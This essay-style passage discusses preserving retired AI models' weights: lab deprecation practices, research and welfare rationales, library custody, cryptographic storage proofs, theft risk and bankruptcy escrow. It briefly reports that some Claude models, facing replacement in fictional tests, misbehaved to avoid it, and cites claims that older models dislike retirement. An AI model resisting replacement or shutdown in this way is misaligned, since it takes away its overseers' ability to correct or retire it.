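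Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and developers can apply for access. In its interview the model said it wanted somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them.

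Anthropic did not promise to do the same for later models, because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company retired Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5 in February 2026, and *Nothing Lasts Forever* reports that Opus 4.1 followed on 5 August, a year after its release. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but has set no date.

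Storing a model is cheap by comparison. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on one ordinary hard drive.

OpenAI's best-known statement is much vaguer. When the company removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that it would keep the weights on a special hard drive to give to future historians. Developers rarely cite history as a reason for keeping weights, but Altman mentioned only one model and gave no date or recipient. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked the company to disclose whether it keeps or deletes the weights of GPT-4o, without asking for access to them.

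OpenAI has published the weights of some models. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, describes the models released in August 2025 as the company's first with open weights since GPT-2. Anyone can therefore run GPT-2 and the 2025 models, but not the models in between that made OpenAI famous.

Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025. According to TecAdmin, Google plans to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models automatically from 1 December 2026. This keeps businesses' software working, but for researchers it is worse than an error message, because they may not notice that their experiments are running on a different model.

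Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so their survival no longer depends on Meta. xAI has done the same with some older models, including Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Elon Musk said then that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but Wolfrath and colleagues still list it as a commercial model. xAI retired Grok 3 in May 2026. A retirement date does not show what happens to a model's weights, and any of these companies may be keeping them without saying so.

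### History and the welfare of models

Anthropic gives four reasons for its promise. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers still have a lot to learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement misbehaved to avoid it, so preserving models may make them safer. Finally, and "most speculatively", models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

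The research reason for keeping models is close to a historian's: it holds even if models feel nothing, and it requires that people be able to run them. Concern for model welfare can lead to quite different rules. *Model Weight Preservation is not enough*, for example, argues that if models might be conscious, each conversation might be a separate subject, so companies should save as many conversations as possible along with the weights. Historians would gain a great deal from such an archive, but it would override the wishes of people who deleted their chats. Respecting a model's request not to be run again could also prevent research on it.

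A retirement interview is a weaker historical source than it sounds. Unlike a retired engineer recalling a meeting, a model does not normally remember its conversations with millions of users, and Anthropic had to tell Opus 3 about its own deployment. The company also acknowledges that context can bias a model's answers. The interview shows how the model talked when its developer asked about retirement, but the accompanying report on the model's use will probably be more valuable to historians.

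Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, says that older Claude models strongly dislike the idea of their retirement and that newer ones mind less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic trains models to take a more positive view of such situations. The models' statements alone cannot show which explanation is right, but researchers with the old weights could return to the question when they have better methods. People on either side of the argument about welfare therefore have a reason to preserve the models. The newsletter is harder to justify to someone who thinks, as The Decoder put it, that Anthropic can't stop humanising its models.

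### Who could keep old models running

*New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history and facilitate research* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2024) proposes several ways to keep old models available, which *AI Model History is Being Lost* summarises. The law could ensure that companies face no penalty for offering outdated models. A company could bring back an old model on request and charge the user for the costs, which would also deter casual misuse. A public body or other third party could host many old models at a lower cost per model. Companies could also publish the weights.

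The essay raises doubts about most of this. A company has little reason to revive a model that might embarrass it, and it could refuse a journalist access. Fees would limit access to people with money, and demand may be too low to support a separate host. Publishing the models would preserve them best, but it might help competitors.

Cost is a weaker objection if the host does not have to run every model all the time. A historian who needs GPT-4 for a week could book it, as readers order manuscripts from off-site storage.

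The librarian Thomas Padilla has argued that research libraries should preserve models. Libraries often outlive companies, have no product to protect, and already look after papers that donors want closed for decades. The tobacco papers are still public because a university library copied them in time.

Libraries already struggle with AI. *On Phantom Limbs, New and Old* (Scheinfeldt, 2026) discusses Dan Cohen's warning that prompts, instructions and harnesses go unsaved when scholars publish work done with AI. Few libraries could protect a model's weights from the foreign intelligence services that want to steal them, or afford the machines to run the model. A library could instead keep the documents, decide who gets access, and leave the weights in a secure computing centre.

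### Proving that the weights still exist

If a company promises to keep a file that nobody else may see, outsiders normally have to trust it. Cryptography can remove some of that need. Suppose a retired model takes up two terabytes:

1. **Commit.** The company divides the file into two million blocks of one megabyte and computes a hash of each, the kind of short fingerprint that ConductAtlas publishes for system cards. It hashes these in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on for 21 rounds until one fingerprint is left. It publishes that fingerprint.
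2. **Challenge.** Every three months, a public lottery picks 460 blocks. The company can't know in advance which ones it will need.
3. **Answer.** The company produces those blocks, each with the 21 other hashes needed to connect it to the published fingerprint.
4. **Verify.** The checker repeats the hashing. If anyone has altered a block, the result will not match.

The random challenge is essential, because a company that had deleted the model could still keep a copy of the fingerprint. If 1% of the blocks are missing, the company passes a check only if none of the 460 randomly chosen blocks is missing. The chance of that is 0.99^460, or slightly under 1%.

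Smaller losses are harder to catch. A company missing one block in a thousand would pass a single check 63% of the time, but ten in a row only about 1% of the time. The company can guard against small losses by adding spare blocks at the outset, which let it rebuild the file as long as no more than 1% is missing. Any loss too large to repair is then large enough to detect. Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski described this combination of checks and spare blocks in 2007 and called it a proof of retrievability.

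The company would not want to hand over 460 megabytes of its weights every three months. It can encrypt the file before computing the fingerprint, so that the checker sees only scrambled data, or use a more complicated proof that reveals no blocks.

Such a proof shows only that a company still has the file it registered, which could be two terabytes of random numbers. To prevent this, an auditor would have to run the file before the model is retired, compare its answers with those of the public model, and confirm that the fingerprint belongs to that file. The proof also can't show that the company still has the decryption key, the old software or a machine that can run it, that nobody has stolen a copy, or that any historian will get access. A failed check reveals a loss only after it has happened, so a second copy somewhere else is still necessary.

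### Theft and misuse

Each extra copy of a model could be stolen. The added risk can be fairly small, because a model in use sits on many connected machines, while an archived one can be kept encrypted and offline in a vault. The custodian can split the decryption key among five institutions so that any three can open the file together. No single thief or dishonest employee could then open it, and the file could still be opened if two shares were lost.

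Old models are also easier to misuse in some ways, since many early ones had poor safeguards. Delayed release suits many documents, but a fixed date for publishing all old weights would be a mistake, because a model's help with a pathogen can stay dangerous for so long. Researchers could instead send questions to a model inside the secure centre and take away only the answers, after these have been checked for dangerous material.

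Some people may have a legal reason to want a model destroyed. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. The Federal Trade Commission has made other companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data. A developer's promise to keep a model's weights cannot override such an order. A court could instead allow a sealed copy for research, although that would do little to reassure someone whose private data the model has memorised.

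### If the company fails

Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. If a developer goes bankrupt, its weights become assets that a court-appointed trustee may sell to pay creditors. The buyer might keep only the newest model. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, its customers' DNA data was among the assets for sale. A non-profit led by one of the company's founders bought the assets, but the customers had no way to ensure that outcome.

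Software escrow is a partial solution. A vendor leaves a copy of its code with a neutral agent, who gives it to customers if the vendor fails. Under a similar agreement, a frontier model's encrypted weights could go to the secure centre, and the library could decide on access. The agreement should also cover a takeover, since a buyer may close the company that signed it. The developer should pay for decades of storage in advance and make the deposit while it is financially healthy, because creditors can challenge gifts made shortly before a bankruptcy.
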